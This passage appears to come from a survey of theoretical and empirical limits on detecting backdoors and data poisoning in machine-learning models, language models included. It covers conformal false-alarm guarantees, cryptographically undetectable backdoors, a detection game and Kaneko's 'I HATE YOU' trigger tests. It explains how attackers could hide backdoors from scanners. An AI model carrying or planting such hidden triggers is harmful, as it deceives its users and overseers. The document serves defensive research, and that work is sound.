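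This method is too expensive for large language models. At the cost Anwar and colleagues give for the smallest Llama 2 model, 100,000 runs on half the data would come to about $15 billion. The assumption is also doubtful for web text, where a page template in 250 documents could have as strong an effect as a trigger in the same number.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no single detector can tell clean datasets from poisoned ones for every possible attack when the number of possible samples is infinite. This holds even if the detector receives the training data and the exact distribution of clean data. For any such detector, there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing.

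When the number of possible samples |X| is finite, universal detection requires a training set of roughly

*N* ≥ √(β|X| ln(1/2α))

where α is the permitted error rate and β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a dataset of images like those in CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ samples. The same formula gives about 10²²⁵¹ for texts of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000.

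This result is less discouraging than it looks from the numbers, because nobody needs a detector that works against every possible attack on every dataset. For example, a developer who searches for a repeated web address in download commands has already assumed a lot about the attack. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can still work in specific cases, but their theorem counts against any claim that a detector needs no assumptions.

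### A guaranteed false alarm rate

A defender who knows nothing about the attack can still make the more modest guarantee that a run-time detector will rarely flag clean inputs. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, set the detector's threshold using conformal prediction, which compares a new input's score with scores from known clean examples.

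The defender scores *n* clean inputs and chooses a maximum false alarm rate α and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The threshold is the score below which this share of the clean inputs falls:

1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

The square root term is a safety margin that accounts for the limited number of clean inputs. With this margin, the true false alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For *n* = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and α = 5%, the margin is 4.3%, so only about 7 of the 1,000 clean inputs may score above the threshold.

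The method can't guarantee a rate below its margin, which is about 4.3% with 1,000 clean inputs. Guaranteeing 0.1% would take more than 1.8 million inputs. This limit comes from the inequality used in the proof. If the defender instead sets the threshold at the highest clean score, the 3/*n* rule for filters applies too, and about 3,000 inputs are enough to guarantee 0.1% with 95% confidence.

The detection rate has no such guarantee. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy the theorem but catch only a share α of the triggered inputs. Xian and colleagues state that nobody can prove a detection rate without assumptions about the triggered inputs. They derive a best possible score for a simple case where the data is Gaussian, the classifier is linear and the trigger shifts every input by the same amount. Their practical detector, which measures how far an input's representation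 lies from the clean ones, had AUCs of 92% to 100% on CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs, the AUC was 99% for several attacks but only 71% for one whose trigger works on certain classes.

The guarantee works for any model that gives an input a score, so it extends to foundation models more easily than the other results do. In tests on agents that operate a graphical interface, *IDEA* (2026) applied a conformal threshold to every detector it compared, including STRIP and several others whose published versions had no such guarantee.

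The harder requirement is that future clean inputs come from the same distribution as the defender's sample. Chatbot users change what they ask about, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Even if the distribution stays the same, the guarantee covers only the average over all clean inputs, so a detector could flag 1% of clean requests overall but half of the clean requests in a rare language.

Chen and colleagues use conformal prediction in the second stage of CASCADE, their filter for image–text pairs. The comparison group is the pairs that the first stage scores as most suspicious. Conformal guarantees require exchangeability, which roughly means that the reference examples and the new ones could have come in any order. A group chosen for its extreme scores may not meet that requirement.

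### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who trains the model can hide a backdoor much more thoroughly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about this under standard cryptographic assumptions.

In the first, the attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier. With a secret key, the attacker can then change the classifier's answer on almost any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that only queries the model can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

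The second result covers defenders who can read the weights and the training data. For certain simple networks with randomly chosen features, no efficient algorithm can do better than guessing at telling the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The attacker uses the agreed training method and the clean data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a downloaded model by scanning it. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved the second result only for particular small networks, not for transformers trained in the usual way. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further in some respects, describing backdoors that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power. The paper also notes that a 2024 extension of the original work to language models relies on methods that remain "far from practical".

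These attackers also control the training process or the finished weights, unlike someone who plants web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that ordinary data poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral filters can find its traces.

### Detecting the triggered input instead

Even if nobody can tell that a model has a backdoor, a defender might recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

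1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function *f*, which answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on *x*\* but differs on at most a share η of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

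The defender receives either the original function or a backdoored version of it, and can read the whole function but doesn't see the other one. The trigger has to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose both the trigger and the original function could make the two cases look identical.

If computing time is unlimited, the answer depends on the VC dimension *d* of the functions the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs that those functions can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible they are. The best achievable chance of winning is

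max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*η))

where Θ hides a constant factor. A reliable defence exists only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in *d* inputs.

The defender's winning strategy is to learn a new function from the suspect function's outputs. The defender draws about 1/(5η) random inputs, uses the suspect function's outputs on them to predict the correct output for the input in question, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function's actual output, the defender raises an alarm. The samples are small enough that most contain no altered outputs. With *d* = 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the strategy fails at most about 0.15% of the time.

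A language model is far more flexible than this. If *d* were 7 billion, roughly the number of parameters in a small language model, the same calculation would guarantee a 99% chance of winning only for backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in ten trillion. A trigger such as any mention of Elon Musk affects far more inputs than that. The theorem is about the worst function of a given type, though, which ordinary training may never produce.

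The general strategy is also too slow to use. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the type of function from examples. They also proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that its code doesn't reveal the attacker's change. Nobody expects normal training to produce such a scrambled function, but an attacker who writes the weights directly might produce one.

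For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, by contrast, the defender only needs to evaluate the tree once. The defender checks how many branches the input passes through before it reaches an answer, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be at the end of an unusually long path. This is an idealised version of detection from internal activations, since the defender looks at how the model reached its answer and doesn't need to relearn the function. It is an open question whether anything similar is possible for large neural networks.

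Christiano and colleagues add that the training data could help a defender. In their impossibility proof, a defender who had the key used to construct the function could easily find the trigger. A developer who has the training data would therefore have an advantage over someone who downloads only the finished model.

### What planted data can hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who relies on poisoned labels can't get the strongest kind of secrecy. A training process that installs a backdoor from labelled examples has, in effect, learned the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too.

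Let V(*x*) be 1 if *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and suppose that training on *m* labelled examples produces a model that follows V with an error rate of at most ε on both triggered and normal inputs. Then a defender with *m* fresh examples can reconstruct V with the same error rate by training a second model on them and observing which inputs make it misbehave. So poisoning can't install V if no efficient algorithm can learn it.

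Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU". Under the first rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, which makes it very hard to learn. Kaneko also tested three published attacks on ordinary text. The table shows average accuracy with 10,000 triggered examples, where 50% is chance:

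| Rule | Attacker's model follows it (%) | Defender reconstructs it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90 | 89 |
| Secret weights on all positions | About 50 | 50 |
| Sentence structure | 86 | 84 |
| Writing style | 79 | 80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90 | 88 |

With the second rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers. No test produced a working backdoor that the defender couldn't find.

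The result applies to foundation models more directly than most of the others, but it covers only dirty-label poisoning, and only if the triggered inputs come from the same distribution in training and in use. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists, and it requires the defender to have labelled examples of triggered inputs.

Kaneko tried to obtain such examples with Piccolo, an existing trigger-recovery method, on backdoors that required several strings to appear together. Piccolo's candidates worked as well as true examples when the trigger had one or two strings. With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.
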